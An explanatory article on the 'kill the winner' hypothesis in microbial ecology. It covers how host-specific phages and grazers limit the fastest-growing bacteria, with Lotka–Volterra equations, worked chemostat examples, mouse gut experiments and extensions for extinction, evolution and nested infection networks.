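# Kill-the-winner dynamics: do enemies suppress whatever multiplies fastest, and would they suppress machines?

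## What does "kill the winner" claim, and where did it come from?

"Kill the winner" is a hypothesis from microbial ecology about why so many kinds of bacteria can live in the same water. It claims that viruses and single-celled predators attack most heavily whichever bacteria are winning the competition for food, which stops any one type from crowding out the rest. T. Frede Thingstad, a marine biologist at the University of Bergen, developed it with several colleagues from the 1990s onward. Little of the reasoning is specific to bacteria, so it might hold for anything that copies itself and has enemies, including computer programs and self-replicating machines. Whether it does depends on what exactly the enemies respond to, which the phrase "kill the winner" leaves vague.

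### A puzzle about plankton

Two populations that live on the same scarce nutrient should not coexist for long, a principle ecologists call competitive exclusion. The reason is easiest to see in a chemostat, a culture vessel that takes in fresh medium at a constant rate and loses the same volume, cells included, through an overflow. Bacteria in the vessel multiply and use up the nutrient until so little remains that they grow only as fast as the overflow removes them. If a second type of bacteria enters, the type that can sustain that growth rate on less nutrient eventually holds the concentration too low for the other, which washes out.

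Natural water looks nothing like that. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why so many species of phytoplankton, the drifting microbes that live by photosynthesis, share the same water when they all need light and the same few minerals. He called this the paradox of the plankton. The same puzzle applies to bacteria, and gene sequencing has made it harder by revealing far more types than anyone had counted before. Thingstad, Pree and colleagues (2015), in *What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?*, suggest that the gap between theory and observation may be wider than ever.

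Ecologists have proposed many explanations for this coexistence. Conditions may change before any species has time to exclude the others, the water may be patchier than it looks, or species may need the nutrients in different proportions. Several of these probably operate at once. Kill the winner is one of the explanations based on selective loss. An enemy that removes the same share of every type has the same effect as a faster overflow, and one competitor still excludes the others. For competitors to coexist, the enemy has to remove a larger share of the best one than of the rest.

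### Grazers and phages

Bacteria in open water have two main kinds of enemy. One is grazers, single-celled predators that engulf and digest bacteria. Most are small swimming cells called flagellates. When bacteria increase, flagellates quickly eat more and multiply, which brings the number of bacteria back down. Thingstad and many other marine biologists think this is why seawater so often holds about a million bacteria per millilitre. Grazers may prefer prey of a certain size or shape, but they discriminate little between species.

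Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, are much more selective. A phage has no metabolism and cannot swim, so it meets a host only by chance as it drifts. It diffuses roughly a hundred times more slowly than a small nutrient molecule, but it collides with a suitable host sooner when there are more of them in each millilitre of water. *Viruses in Marine Planktonic Systems* (Fuhrman and Suttle, 1993) describes how the phage then attaches to a specific site on the cell's surface and injects its genetic material. In a lytic infection, the cell makes new phages, often tens to hundreds of them, and bursts. In cultures of two marine bacteria, the average time from infection to bursting was close to the time an uninfected cell needs to divide.

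Free phages quickly lose their ability to infect cells. Three cultured marine phages lost between 22 and 67 per cent of their infectivity per day in dark coastal water, and sunlight destroyed it much faster. A phage population grows if, on average, more than one phage from each burst successfully infects another cell, and shrinks if fewer than one does. Each phage population therefore needs a minimum density of hosts to persist. The studies that Fuhrman and Suttle reviewed suggest that infections spread fast above about 10,000 host cells per millilitre, though they can spread slowly at densities as low as ten.

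Most marine viruses infect members of a single species or genus, and some only certain strains. Two biologists who isolated the first virus known to kill phytoplankton in the sea tested it on 35 species of algae from five classes, and it infected only one. An outbreak in one type therefore does not spread to its competitors, which take up the nutrients the infected type no longer uses.

Some phages, called temperate phages, can also infect a cell through lysogeny, in which their genes join the host's genome and the cell copies them each time it divides. The host survives, sometimes for many generations, until damage, such as from ultraviolet light, triggers the lytic cycle. Kill the winner is a hypothesis about lytic infection, and there are rival hypotheses that start from lysogeny.

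### How the idea took shape

For decades marine biologists believed that viruses were rare in the sea. Wommack and Colwell (2000), in *Virioplankton*, attribute this to the counting method. Researchers looked only for viruses that infect bacteria they could grow in the laboratory, and only 1 or 2 per cent of the bacteria in natural water will grow there. In 1988 two groups counted virus particles directly and found on the order of a million per millilitre, a discovery that Fuhrman and Suttle note needed no new technology. Later surveys generally found five to ten viruses for every bacterium.

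It did change how biologists explained bacterial deaths. They had treated grazers as the only serious cause, although grazers often ate fewer bacteria than were produced. Fuhrman and Suttle estimated that viruses caused perhaps 6 to 60 per cent of bacterial deaths, a wide range that reflected how rough the methods were. They also linked viruses to Hutchinson's paradox, arguing that because infection spreads fastest where hosts are dense, viruses may hold back the species that would otherwise dominate. They had little direct evidence for this in nature. The best came from large seawater enclosures, where blooms of the alga *Emiliania huxleyi* collapsed just as virus-like particles appeared inside the cells.

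Thingstad reached the same idea by a different route, starting from grazers. In the 1980s researchers found bacteria that were short of phosphorus and yet lived alongside phytoplankton that needed it too. Bacteria are thought to be the better competitors for phosphate, so they should have taken it all until the phytoplankton dwindled and the bacteria ran short of carbon instead. The proposed explanation was that grazers called flagellates keep the bacteria too few to use up the phosphate. Here bacteria as a whole are the winner, and grazers do the killing. According to Thingstad, Pree and colleagues, the theory was originally built to explain this coexistence.

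Thingstad and Lignell (1997), in *Theoretical models for the control of bacterial growth rate, abundance, diversity*, applied the argument within the bacterial community. Much of their paper is about how much organic carbon bacteria consume. They built four classes of model from three possible limits on growth (carbon, phosphate or nitrogen) and two causes of death (flagellates or viruses). In all four, they assumed that grazers control the number of bacteria. In two, viruses changed neither that number nor the community's growth rate at steady state, but in all four, viruses appeared to control diversity.

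So grazers set the size of the community and viruses determine how it divides among types. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose grazing holds the community at a million cells per millilitre, and each type has its own phage, which needs 10,000 hosts per millilitre to persist. Without phages, the best competitor would make up the whole million, but its phage holds it at 10,000. The second-best competitor then grows until its own phage stops it at 10,000, as does the third, and so on until the water holds a hundred types. Wommack and Colwell report that Thingstad and others, using plausible values for burst size, decay and encounter rates, arrived at about a hundred coexisting virus-host pairs.

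Thingstad's *Elements of a theory for the mechanisms controlling abundance, diversity* (2000) uses the slogan and combines unselective grazing with host-specific viruses in a single set of predator–prey equations. In the model, viruses let competing species coexist, and differences in how well those species take up nutrients determine how many viruses there are. Every surviving type must have losses equal to its growth. A type that grows much faster than the slowest survivor can therefore stay level only if viruses kill the surplus, and a larger surplus supports more viruses. Thingstad compared the model with the familiar ratio of about ten viruses to one bacterium, and with estimates that viruses cause 10 to 50 per cent of bacterial losses. Both figures were already in the literature, so agreement with them made the model plausible but tested it only weakly.

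Ten years later Thingstad co-wrote a review of the subject with Winter, Bouvier and colleagues, *Trade-Offs between Competition and Defense Specialists among Unicellular Planktonic Organisms* (2010). It presents the hypothesis as a trade-off. Competition specialists grow faster than defence specialists but lose more members to enemies. The growth rate that a defence specialist gives up is its cost of resistance. This cost matters because a type that could resist every phage and still grow faster than the others would take over. The review also compares the system to a Russian doll. Grazers that select prey by size or shape kill winners at the upper level, and viruses kill winners among the bacteria inside it.

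Winter and colleagues found support for many parts of the hypothesis, but they did not think anyone had tested it thoroughly. A thorough test would require measuring how fast each competing population takes up nutrients, and how readily each virus population attaches to hosts and decays. Nobody had good ways to measure these rates in a natural community.

The early models also left unclear what counts as a "type". Thingstad, Våge and colleagues (2014) point out in *A theoretical analysis of how strain-specific viruses can control microbial species diversity* that these models described only "host groups", without settling whether these were species or strains within a species. The question became pressing with SAR11, a group of bacteria that often dominates the open ocean. When biologists discovered viruses that infect SAR11, some inferred that its success must come from superior competitive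 ability rather than good defences. Thingstad, Våge and colleagues replied that phages may control each strain separately, in which case a species with many strains can be very common even though phages hold most of its strains down.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because an abundant species with plenty of viruses no longer counts as evidence against it. Thingstad, Pree and colleagues conceded in 2015 that no evidence had yet clearly supported or refuted the hypothesis. They attributed this partly to field data based on a marker gene that distinguishes species better than strains.

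### Three claims under one name

People now use "kill the winner" for at least three claims. The growth claim is that enemies kill the fastest-growing type at the highest rate. The abundance claim is that they kill the most common type at the highest rate. The diversity claim is that enemies allow more types to survive than would without them. The growth and abundance claims are easy to confuse because most people picture a winner as both fast-growing and common.

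Thingstad and co-workers made the growth claim and the diversity claim. In *Optimal Defense Strategies in an Idealized Microbial Food Web* (2014), Våge, Storesund and colleagues, including Thingstad, define the winner as the fastest-growing organism, the one that would win if there were no selective losses. With enemies present, the winner may be scarce. Thingstad, Pree and colleagues state that the fastest-growing strains suffer the main viral losses and are not the dominant strains. In their worked example with three imaginary species, the species with the highest maximum growth rate ended up with 10 per cent of all cells. Another, whose maximum was 30 per cent lower, held 86 per cent, because each step of resistance slowed its growth less and protected it more.

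Density does enter the model, which helps to explain the confusion. A type that becomes common meets more of its phages, which multiply and then cut it back. Once the system settles, how common the type is depends on how hard it is to infect and how long its phages last, while the share of its cells that phages kill each day depends on how fast it grows. This share is the per-capita risk, the chance that an enemy kills any one individual in a given time. A common type can therefore account for many of the deaths even if each of its cells faces a fairly low risk.

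The claim about abundance comes separately from Fuhrman and Suttle's argument about dense hosts, but it was combined early with the claim about growth rate. Wommack and Colwell, who credit Thingstad and Lignell with the model, describe viruses that destroy only strains that are both highly concentrated and growing fast. Instead of a steady state, they describe a pulse of nutrients that sets off a bloom of one species. Once the bloom crosses a threshold, an epidemic brings it down, while the total counts of bacteria and viruses barely change.

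Researchers still differ on whether the "winner" is the fastest-growing type or the most abundant. Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen (2022), in *From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems*, describe phages as preying mostly on fast growers. A review of phages in the human gut, *The role of bacteriophages in shaping bacterial composition and diversity* (2023), does not distinguish "dominant" from "fast-growing". Abedon (2026), in *Killing the Winner (Kill the Winner)*, defines the term as frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's prospects change with its share of the population, and does not mention growth in the definition. Connors, Coker and colleagues (2026), in *An Explicit Test of Kill the Winner*, state the hypothesis in terms of the most abundant bacteria and then compare losses with predicted growth rates.

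What counts as evidence depends on the definition. A common, slow-growing bacterium that phages seldom kill contradicts the abundance claim but is expected under the growth claim. Each claim therefore has to be checked separately against the laboratory cultures and field measurements discussed later. The diversity claim needs its own evidence even where the growth claim holds, because phages might kill the fastest growers at the highest rate in water where the bacteria would have coexisted anyway by eating different things.

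## Why would a virus hold down the fastest-growing host?

Phages multiply by killing their hosts. As long as a host grows faster than its phages kill it, the phages have more and more cells to infect, so their numbers rise until killing catches up with growth. A faster-growing host therefore ends up with more phages rather than more cells. Two equations are enough to show this, and most kill-the-winner theory about competition, defence and diversity follows from them.

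### Two equations

In the 1920s the American statistician Alfred Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra independently described a predator and its prey with a pair of equations. Prey multiply at a steady rate unless a predator catches them. Predators multiply in proportion to what they catch and die at a steady rate. Lotka and Volterra assumed that doubling either population doubles the number of catches. The kill-the-winner model uses one such pair of equations for each type of bacteria and the phage that infects it.

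Suppose several types share a chemostat. Call the number of cells of type i in each litre Hᵢ, and the number of its free phages Vᵢ. The cells divide at a rate μᵢ and the overflow removes them at a rate D. Phages infect each cell at a rate φVᵢ, where φ is a constant that reflects how readily phage and host meet and how often a meeting leads to infection. The number of hosts then changes at the rate

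dHᵢ/dt = (μᵢ − D − φVᵢ) Hᵢ

Each infection uses up one phage and releases m new ones, a net gain of m − 1. Free phages disappear at a rate L, partly through decay and partly through the overflow. Their number changes at the rate

dVᵢ/dt = ((m − 1)φHᵢ − L) Vᵢ

At a steady state neither number changes, so both brackets must equal zero. That gives

Hᵢ = L / ((m − 1)φ)

Vᵢ = (μᵢ − D) / φ

Phages stop increasing only when hosts are so scarce that each phage just replaces itself, so the phages' equation determines the number of hosts. Hosts stop increasing only when there are enough phages to cancel their growth, so the hosts' equation determines the number of phages. The growth rate μᵢ therefore affects how many phages there are but not how many hosts. *Population cycles and species diversity in dynamic Kill-the-Winner model of microbial ecosystems* (Maslov and Sneppen, 2017) points out that this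 allows several types of host to live on one nutrient.

Rearranging the last formula gives φVᵢ = μᵢ − D. The left side is the per-capita risk from phages. The right side is the host's surplus growth, beyond what replaces the cells lost through the overflow. The type with the largest surplus faces the largest risk, however common it is.

Part of the answer is arithmetic, because something has to remove the surplus from any population that reproduces but stays constant in size. The biological claim is that phages remove it, and that they can do so without wiping out the host.

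### A worked example

Thingstad and colleagues chose values meant to suit marine bacteria. Each burst releases 40 phages, and φ is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ litres per hour. Phages decay at 0.012 per hour and the overflow removes another 0.1 per hour, so L is 0.112 per hour. The host settles at 0.112 / (39 × 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰), or about 1.9 × 10⁷ cells per litre.

If the host's surplus growth is 0.05 per hour, the formula gives 3.3 × 10⁸ phages per litre, and they kill about 5 per cent of the cells each hour. If the surplus doubles to 0.10, the number of phages doubles to 6.7 × 10⁸ per litre and the risk to each cell also doubles, but the host stays at 1.9 × 10⁷ cells per litre.

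Xue and Goldenfeld (2017), in *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model*, solved a similar model for ten strains. The fastest strain grew 60 per cent faster than the slowest, but the phages had identical traits apart from which strain they infected. At steady state all ten strains were equally common, but by the published formula the fastest strain had about 1.6 times as many phages as the slowest.

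When growth speeds up, real populations would swing above and below their new steady state. Hosts increase first, and phages then multiply past the number needed to stop that increase. Hosts drop below their steady level, many phages decay before they find a cell, and the cycle starts again. With the numbers above and a surplus of 0.10, a small swing takes about two and a half days. Korytowski and Smith (2018), in *Permanence and Stability of a Kill the Winner Model in Marine Ecology*, proved that in a version with grazers no population dies out, and that each one's long-term average equals its steady-state value even if the swings never fade, so the steady state is best read as an average. The proof treats populations as continuous quantities, but real populations are made of whole cells, and chance can still eliminate a small one.

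The swings also show in what sense phages attack whatever is common. *How Metagenomics Has Transformed Our Understanding of Bacteriophages in Microbiome Research* gives the usual explanation of kill the winner, which is that a phage is more likely to run into an abundant host, so abundant bacteria suffer more infections. Each phage is indeed more likely to meet an abundant host, but each bacterium's risk of infection is φVᵢ, which depends on the number of its phages, not on the number of other cells of its type. Being common therefore raises this risk only after the phages have had time to multiply. What counts as common also differs from host to host, because a host's phages increase whenever it exceeds its own steady level, even if other types are far more numerous.

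### The fewest hosts a phage can live on

The steady number of hosts is also the smallest number that can sustain the phage. *Quantitative Models of In Vitro Bacteriophage–Host Dynamics* (Cairns, Timms and colleagues, 2009) derives it by following a single free phage, which either infects a cell, at a rate φH, or disappears, at a rate L. Its chance of infecting a cell before it disappears is φH / (φH + L). If a phage that infects a cell leaves m descendants, the population grows when m times that chance exceeds one. Solving for H gives L / ((m − 1)φ) again, which the paper calls the proliferation threshold. With a burst size of 40, a phage population can hold steady even if 39 out of 40 phages never infect a cell.

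The threshold exists only because phages disappear, so the longer they last, the rarer they keep their hosts. *Active bacteriophage biocontrol and therapy on sub-millimeter scales* notes that if phages lasted forever, any density of hosts above zero would be enough. In the worked example, most of the loss comes from the overflow. Without it, L would fall to 0.012, and the phage could hold its host down to about 2,000 cells per millilitre instead of 19,000.

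Phages have a matching threshold, which Cairns and colleagues call the inundation threshold. Hosts decline when the number of phages is above it. Apart from a small term for mutation, it equals the growth rate divided by the infection constant, as in the formula for Vᵢ. The system is in a steady state when both populations are exactly at their thresholds.

In experiments cited by Cairns and colleagues, the proliferation threshold for several kinds of bacteria in liquid culture was about 10,000 cells per millilitre. That is close to the 19,000 in the worked example, which was not built to match it. In an animal the threshold can be much higher. Bertola, Wenner and colleagues (2026), in *Microbiota-constrained bacterial density limits phage infection in the gut*, gave mice *Escherichia coli* and then a phage that attaches to the capsule, a sugar coat around the cell. In ordinary mice, the resident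 gut microbes kept *E. coli* to a few hundred thousand cells per gram of faeces or fewer, and in most animals the phage was undetectable after two days. In mice on antibiotics, *E. coli* reached about ten billion cells per gram, the phage multiplied, and mutants without a capsule took over. These mutants did not appear when *E. coli* was below about a million cells per gram.

In another experiment, the same group gave antibiotic-treated mice equal numbers of a normal strain and a strain without a capsule. Without phages, the two remained about equally common. With phages, the normal strain fell by several orders of magnitude and then held steady at about 2.4 million cells per gram, alongside a far larger resistant population. The phage could still infect nearly all the survivors tested. In six of the ten animals the phage died out, and in some of those the normal strain then began to recover.

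This is very close to what the formula for Hᵢ implies, but it is weaker evidence for the mechanism because a gut is not mixed the way a stirred vessel is. A day after treatment there were about 400 phages for every susceptible cell, and some of those cells may have survived because phages could not reach them. Bertola and colleagues leave open where the survivors live.

### Where the spare nutrient goes

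A phage that holds down its host also leaves nutrients unused. In the worked example, the inflow carries enough phosphate for 4 × 10⁸ cells per litre. Without phages, the best competitor would use all of it. Once a phage has reduced that competitor to 1.9 × 10⁷ cells per litre, it uses less than 5 per cent of the phosphate, and the concentration of free phosphate rises. Poorer competitors can then establish themselves one after another, and each one's own phage holds it at its own threshold.

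Twenty hosts at 1.9 × 10⁷ cells each use up nearly all the phosphate. The remainder would feed about 1.7 × 10⁷ more cells, too few to sustain another phage. The last type that can persist is therefore limited only by the shortage of phosphate, and it grows exactly as fast as the overflow removes it. The surplus growth of every other type is thus the difference between its growth rate and that of this last and slowest type. Korytowski and Smith likewise find that the number of phages on each host, scaled by how infectious they are, equals the difference in growth rate between that host and the resistant one.

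If the phosphate supply doubles, the first twenty hosts stay at the same abundance, because phosphate does not appear in the formula for Hᵢ. The extra phosphate supports about twenty more host types. These newcomers are poorer competitors, so free phosphate has to settle at a higher concentration before they can grow as fast as the overflow removes them. At that concentration the first twenty grow faster, and their phages increase accordingly.

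This assumes that further susceptible types are available. If none arrives, the extra phosphate goes to the type that phages do not control. *Optimal Defense Strategies in an Idealized Microbial Food Web* models a community of one competition specialist, one fully protected defence specialist and one predator. The competition specialist and the predator each keep the same biomass at every nutrient level, while the defence specialist increases in step with the total. Competition specialists should therefore dominate nutrient-poor waters and defence specialists nutrient-rich ones.

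Thingstad assumed that grazers, rather than phosphate, limit the total number of bacteria in the sea. In Korytowski and Smith's equations for this case, raising every type's growth rate by the same amount supports more grazers but leaves the bacteria and phages unchanged. So more food means more types only where food limits the size of the whole community.

The formulas also suggest how to interpret the ratio of viruses to bacteria, which marine biologists have measured for decades. Dividing phages by hosts gives (m − 1)(μᵢ − D) / L, in which φ cancels out. In the worked example, a host with a surplus of 0.05 per hour has about 17 phages per cell, and one with a surplus of 0.10 has about 35. Våge, Pree and Thingstad interpret the ratio in a similar way. On this interpretation, a high ratio would be a sign of unequal growth rates, but a poor measure of how much viruses reduce the total number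 of bacteria.

### Why the commonest type may be the best defended

A host's steady number is higher if the host is harder to infect, if each infected cell releases fewer phages, or if those phages disappear sooner. The host's growth rate has no effect on it. The first two factors depend partly on the host's defences. The table adds a partly defended host to the two from the worked example. This host is half as easy to infect, but its defence reduces its surplus growth to half that of the fast host.

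| Host | Surplus growth, equal to risk per cell (per hour) | φ (litres per hour) | Cells per litre | Phages per litre | Cells killed per litre per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.05 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| Fast | 0.10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁶ |
| Defended | 0.05 | 0.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁶ |

The defended host is twice as common as the fast one but has the same number of phages and loses the same number of cells, so each of its cells has half the risk of dying. A biologist who counted only phages or dead cells could not tell the two hosts apart.

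In the extreme case, the chemostat holds only one susceptible host and one slower-growing type that no phage can infect. The resistant type then makes up about 95 per cent of the cells.

All this depends on resistance slowing a host's growth, because otherwise the resistant type would take over. In Korytowski and Smith's model, all the populations can coexist at a steady state only if the resistant type grows slowest, though it must still grow fast enough to survive the grazing and the overflow.

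There are good biological reasons to expect resistance to slow a cell's growth. *Frequency Locking to Environmental Forcing Suppresses Oscillatory Extinction in Phage-Bacteria Interactions* (2025) notes that phages often attach to surface proteins that the cell needs for taking up nutrients. A cell that alters those proteins to keep phages out may therefore feed less well. Other defences may burden the cell differently. Thingstad and colleagues speculate that CRISPR, which bacteria use to store snippets of viral genes and recognise the virus later, could take many resources to run but few to extend to one more virus. A species with such a system would start at a disadvantage and then add resistant strains with little further loss of growth.

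A species' abundance can depend less on how fast it grows than on how much protection it gets for each unit of growth it gives up. In one simulation, Thingstad and colleagues gave 13 species random traits and let each split into increasingly resistant strains. Four species failed to establish. Among the other nine, an index of the trade-off between growth and protection accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in abundance. The species that became most common was only a moderate competitor, but it gave up little growth for its defences. Another species started out growing fast, gave up a lot of growth for resistance and ended up very rare.

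Resistance also has a limit. In their single-species example, the maximum growth rate starts at 1.0 per hour, and each step of resistance cuts it by 10 per cent. After 21 steps, another would make the strain grow too slowly to replace the cells lost to an overflow of 0.1 per hour.

Each step of defence may also reduce competitive ability by more than the last, instead of by the same amount. In *Optimal Defense Strategies in an Idealized Microbial Food Web*, where defence can be partial, the competition specialist, the defended type and their shared predator coexist only if the first steps of defence reduce competitive ability a little and the later ones reduce it a lot. As long as all three are present, natural selection favours a defended type halfway between pure competition and pure defence. That is generally not the strategy that would make it most abundant.

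### The same idea on a rocky shore

Ecologists knew of a similar effect among larger organisms long before anyone applied it to phages. In 1966 Robert Paine reported an experiment in which he kept removing starfish from a stretch of shore in Washington State. The starfish's prey, first barnacles and then mussels, spread over the rock, and the number of species fell from fifteen to eight. Ecologists call it keystone predation when a predator suppresses the best competitor and so leaves room for weaker ones. Ehrlich and Gaedke treat kill the winner as the microbial version of this mechanism, with the same trade-off between competing well and being well defended.

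A starfish eats many kinds of prey, whereas in the phage model each host has its own enemy. In simple models like this, the number of competitors that can coexist at a steady state cannot exceed the number of separate factors limiting them. One nutrient and one shared predator can therefore support at most two types, one specialised in competing for the nutrient and the other in resisting the predator. Each additional phage that infects only one type makes room for one more type of host, so phages could in principle explain how hundreds of types of bacteria coexist, while a single grazer could not.

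A shared predator can also turn the better competitor into the loser. A partly defended type still feeds the predator, and the larger predator population then kills more of the vulnerable competitor. In *Optimal Defense Strategies in an Idealized Microbial Food Web*, adding nutrients widens the range of conditions in which the defended type drives out the better competitor this way. *Inducible defenses, competition and shared predation in planktonic food chains* describes a similar reversal in an experiment with two plankton herbivores. The undefended herbivore won when there was no predator. When the experimenters added a carnivore that ate both, the undefended herbivore crashed, and in some of the food webs it was undetectable for most of the experiment.

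A phage that infects only one host cannot live off that host's competitors in this way. If its host falls below the threshold, the phage declines too, giving the host a chance to recover. When enemies are less selective, suppressing the winner may not preserve diversity. In *The interaction between predation and competition*, Chase, Abrams and colleagues review claims that predation strengthens competition, weakens it or hardly affects it, and they trace part of the disagreement to confusion about what the terms mean.

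### What the model assumes

The model assumes that each phage infects one type of host and that each host type has one phage. Real phages often infect several strains. *Mechanisms of Multi-strain Coexistence in Host-Phage Systems with Nested Infection Networks* (Jover, Cortez and Weitz, 2013) shows that many types can still coexist when the phages' host ranges overlap, but only under added conditions. One of these is that the more susceptible hosts grow faster.

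Phages must also reproduce from the hosts they kill. They hold back a fast grower because its growth produces more of them. If their number were fixed, any host whose surplus growth exceeded φV would keep increasing until it ran short of food, and any host with a smaller surplus would die out. The infection also has to be lytic. *Distinguishing Lytic and Temperate Infection Dynamics in the Environment* compares the standard equations with a version in which viruses kill less when hosts multiply quickly, as temperate phages may do.

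Multiplying φ by the two densities is accurate only if phages and cells are well mixed. *The habits of highly effective phages* describes good mixing and uniform conditions throughout the vessel as the usual assumptions. They suit a stirred culture and are a fair approximation for open water. In a gut or a film of bacteria on a surface, phages may destroy every host in one spot and never reach the next, so an average density can be misleading.

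Resistance must put the host at a disadvantage in some other way, for the reasons already given. This is probably the assumption that varies most from case to case, because a mutation that ruins a nutrient channel and one that changes an unimportant part of the cell surface can both stop the same phage. Chemostat experiments can test whether resistance has such a disadvantage in practice.

The equations also assume that φ and m do not depend on how fast the host is growing. But a phage uses the cell's machinery to copy itself, and a slow-growing cell may produce fewer phages or have fewer receptors for them to attach to. *Growth-Dependent Predation and Generalized Transduction of Antimicrobial Resistance by Bacteriophage* tests models in which one or both of these fall as bacterial growth slows. If faster growth raised the burst size from 40 to 80 in the worked example, the host would settle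 at about 0.95 × 10⁷ cells per litre, half its former number. The fastest grower would then be rarer than its competitors as well as more heavily attacked.

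## Does the model survive extinction, evolution and less selective viruses?

In the basic equations, a population can shrink to a thousandth of a cell and still recover, so no type goes extinct by chance. Types also never evolve, and each phage infects only its own host. Modellers have dropped these assumptions one at a time. In most of the resulting models, phages still kill the fastest-growing types at the highest rate, but a fixed set of types coexists less easily.

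### Chance extinctions

Xue and Goldenfeld simulated their ten strains twice. With the standard equations, the populations oscillated at first, then settled, and all ten strains persisted. The second simulation used the same average rates but treated each division, infection and decay as a separate random event. Strains then went extinct one after another, and each one's phage died out for lack of hosts. All the bacteria were gone by about time 74, which is roughly enough time for an average strain to double a hundred times if it grew unhindered.

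The published values imply only about 25 cells per strain in these populations, few enough for ordinary chance to kill them all. By contrast, a strain that phages hold at 10,000 cells per millilitre has ten million cells in a litre of seawater. Xue and Goldenfeld also caution that a well-mixed model describes only a small volume, which the surrounding water could restock. The simulation therefore shows that a strain can die out from the steady state, but it gives little indication of how soon a real strain would.

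Large populations can also die out if their swings are deep enough. *Frequency Locking to Environmental Forcing Suppresses Oscillatory Extinction in Phage-Bacteria Interactions* models one host and one phage, and counts a population as extinct once it falls below one individual per unit of volume. Fast-growing hosts survived best when the phage infected poorly, but slow-growing hosts survived best when it infected readily, because fast growth then led to larger swings and deeper crashes. A regular rise and fall in how many bacteria the environment could support sometimes prevented extinction by locking the swings to its own rhythm and making them smaller. The host has no competitors in this model, so the results don't show which strain would win.

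### Evolution replaces what chance removes

Xue and Goldenfeld then let bacteria and phages mutate into neighbouring strains. When mutations were very rare, the community still collapsed. At an intermediate rate, most strains stayed near extinction until one that happened to face few phages multiplied and became dominant. Its phages then multiplied and reduced its numbers, which made room for another strain. At a high rate, all the strains stayed close to their steady numbers.

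The high rate in the example is hard to believe, because at that rate a cell would change strain about as often as it divides. The intermediate rate is about 70 times lower. If real communities work like that, their diversity consists of strains replacing one another over time, and a sample taken on one day would contain a few common strains that would later be replaced.

Bacteria can also pick up defences from one another. Cui, Fendley and colleagues (2024), in *A model of pan-immunity maintenance by horizontal gene transfer*, argue that earlier models keep their diversity only at unrealistic mutation rates, and they study gene exchange instead. Their model has 40 defence genes and each strain carries two, which makes 780 possible strains. A phage can infect a strain only if it carries the counter-genes to both.

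The outcome depended on how many genes the whole bacterial population exchanged per generation. With a million bacteria and about 50 exchanges, all 40 genes persisted but individual strains died out. Each strain grew rapidly until a matching phage appeared and destroyed it. By then a few of its descendants had swapped in a different defence gene, and they grew rapidly in turn. With about 1,000 exchanges, more than the number of possible strains, every strain persisted. With fewer than 40 exchanges, the community lost genes as well as strains.

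All strains in this model grow equally fast, so the model tests only the diversity claim. The "winner" at any moment is a strain whose phage has not arrived yet.

### Sudden collapses

A phage that arrives from elsewhere, or mutates so that it can infect a new host, may destroy most of that host's population in a single outbreak. In one laboratory culture, the phage T7 reduced the *E. coli* population by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. In *Diversity waves in collapse-driven population dynamics* (2015), Maslov and Sneppen simulated communities in which populations grow until they suddenly collapse. They compared collapses that mostly hit large populations with collapses that mostly hit small ones. Two years later, they developed the version in which collapses mostly hit large populations into a model of kill-the-winner dynamics.

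In the 2017 model, several strains share an environment that supports a fixed total number of cells. Every so often one strain collapses, for example to a thousandth of its size. A strain's chance of being the next to collapse equals its share of all cells. Between collapses, faster-growing strains increase relative to slower ones.

A strain persists only if its gains balance its losses. Call its growth rate g, and let g₀ be the rate at which a strain would merely hold its share between collapses. If the average time between collapses is Δt, each collapse leaves a fraction γ of the population, and the strain suffers a fraction c of all collapses, then

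(g − g₀)Δt = c |ln γ|

A strain with twice the excess growth therefore collapses twice as often. Because its chance of collapse equals its share, it is also twice as common on average. In the steady-state model, by contrast, growth rate has no effect on a host's abundance. Strains that grow more slowly than g₀ die out. In one run that began with eight strains, only the three fastest were left after about a hundred collapses.

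So fast growth is an advantage in the model, even though fast growers crash most often. In the model, more frequent collapses also let more strains survive, since the fastest has less time to pull ahead. The severity of the collapses matters less. By the model's formula, cutting a population to a millionth instead of a thousandth only doubles the number of surviving strains.

Fast growers do well here because each collapse kills the same proportion of a population, however fast it was growing. In *Frequency Locking to Environmental Forcing*, fast growth made the crash deeper, and a deep enough crash wiped out the population for good. Whether fast or slow growth is better therefore depends on whether some cells reliably survive to rebuild the population.

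The model assumes that larger populations are more likely to collapse, so it cannot be evidence for the abundance claim. But the assumption does affect the result. When collapses did not depend on population size, or mainly hit small populations, the number of strains rose and fell in waves instead of staying roughly constant.

### Phages that infect several hosts

Korytowski and Smith point out that Thingstad considered the rule of one host per phage a weakness of his own hypothesis. *Mechanisms of Multi-strain Coexistence in Host-Phage Systems with Nested Infection Networks* replaces that rule with a nested network, a pattern found repeatedly in 38 studies of which phages infect which bacteria. In this pattern, the most specialised phage infects only the most vulnerable host. The next phage infects that host and one more, and so on, up to a generalist that infects every host and is the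 only phage that can infect the most resistant one.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a community can persist.

| Phage | Hosts it infects | Hosts it needs per millilitre | Resulting number of the added host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | A | 10,000 | A: 10,000 |
| Intermediate | A and B | 16,000 | B: 6,000 |
| Generalist | A, B and C | 30,000 | C: 14,000 |

The specialist holds host A at 10,000 cells. The intermediate phage needs 16,000 hosts and gets 10,000 of them from A, so B settles at the remaining 6,000. The generalist needs 30,000 and gets 16,000 from A and B, so C settles at 14,000.

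This works only under three conditions. A phage with a wider host range must need more hosts, because it is worse at infecting them, produces fewer offspring or decays faster. If the intermediate phage needed only 8,000 hosts, it would keep A too rare for the specialist to survive. A host that more phages can infect must also grow faster, so A must outgrow B, and B must outgrow C. Finally, the environment must support more than the 30,000 hosts the generalist needs.

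When the better-defended of two hosts also grew faster in the model, the other host died out, followed by the phage that depended on it. But with one phage per host, types can coexist whatever the order of their growth rates.

At the steady state in this model, the combined risk to a cell from all its phages is still proportional to its growth rate, but a host's abundance does not follow its growth rate. In the example, B has the middle growth rate but is the rarest host, because the intermediate phage needs only slightly more hosts than the specialist does.

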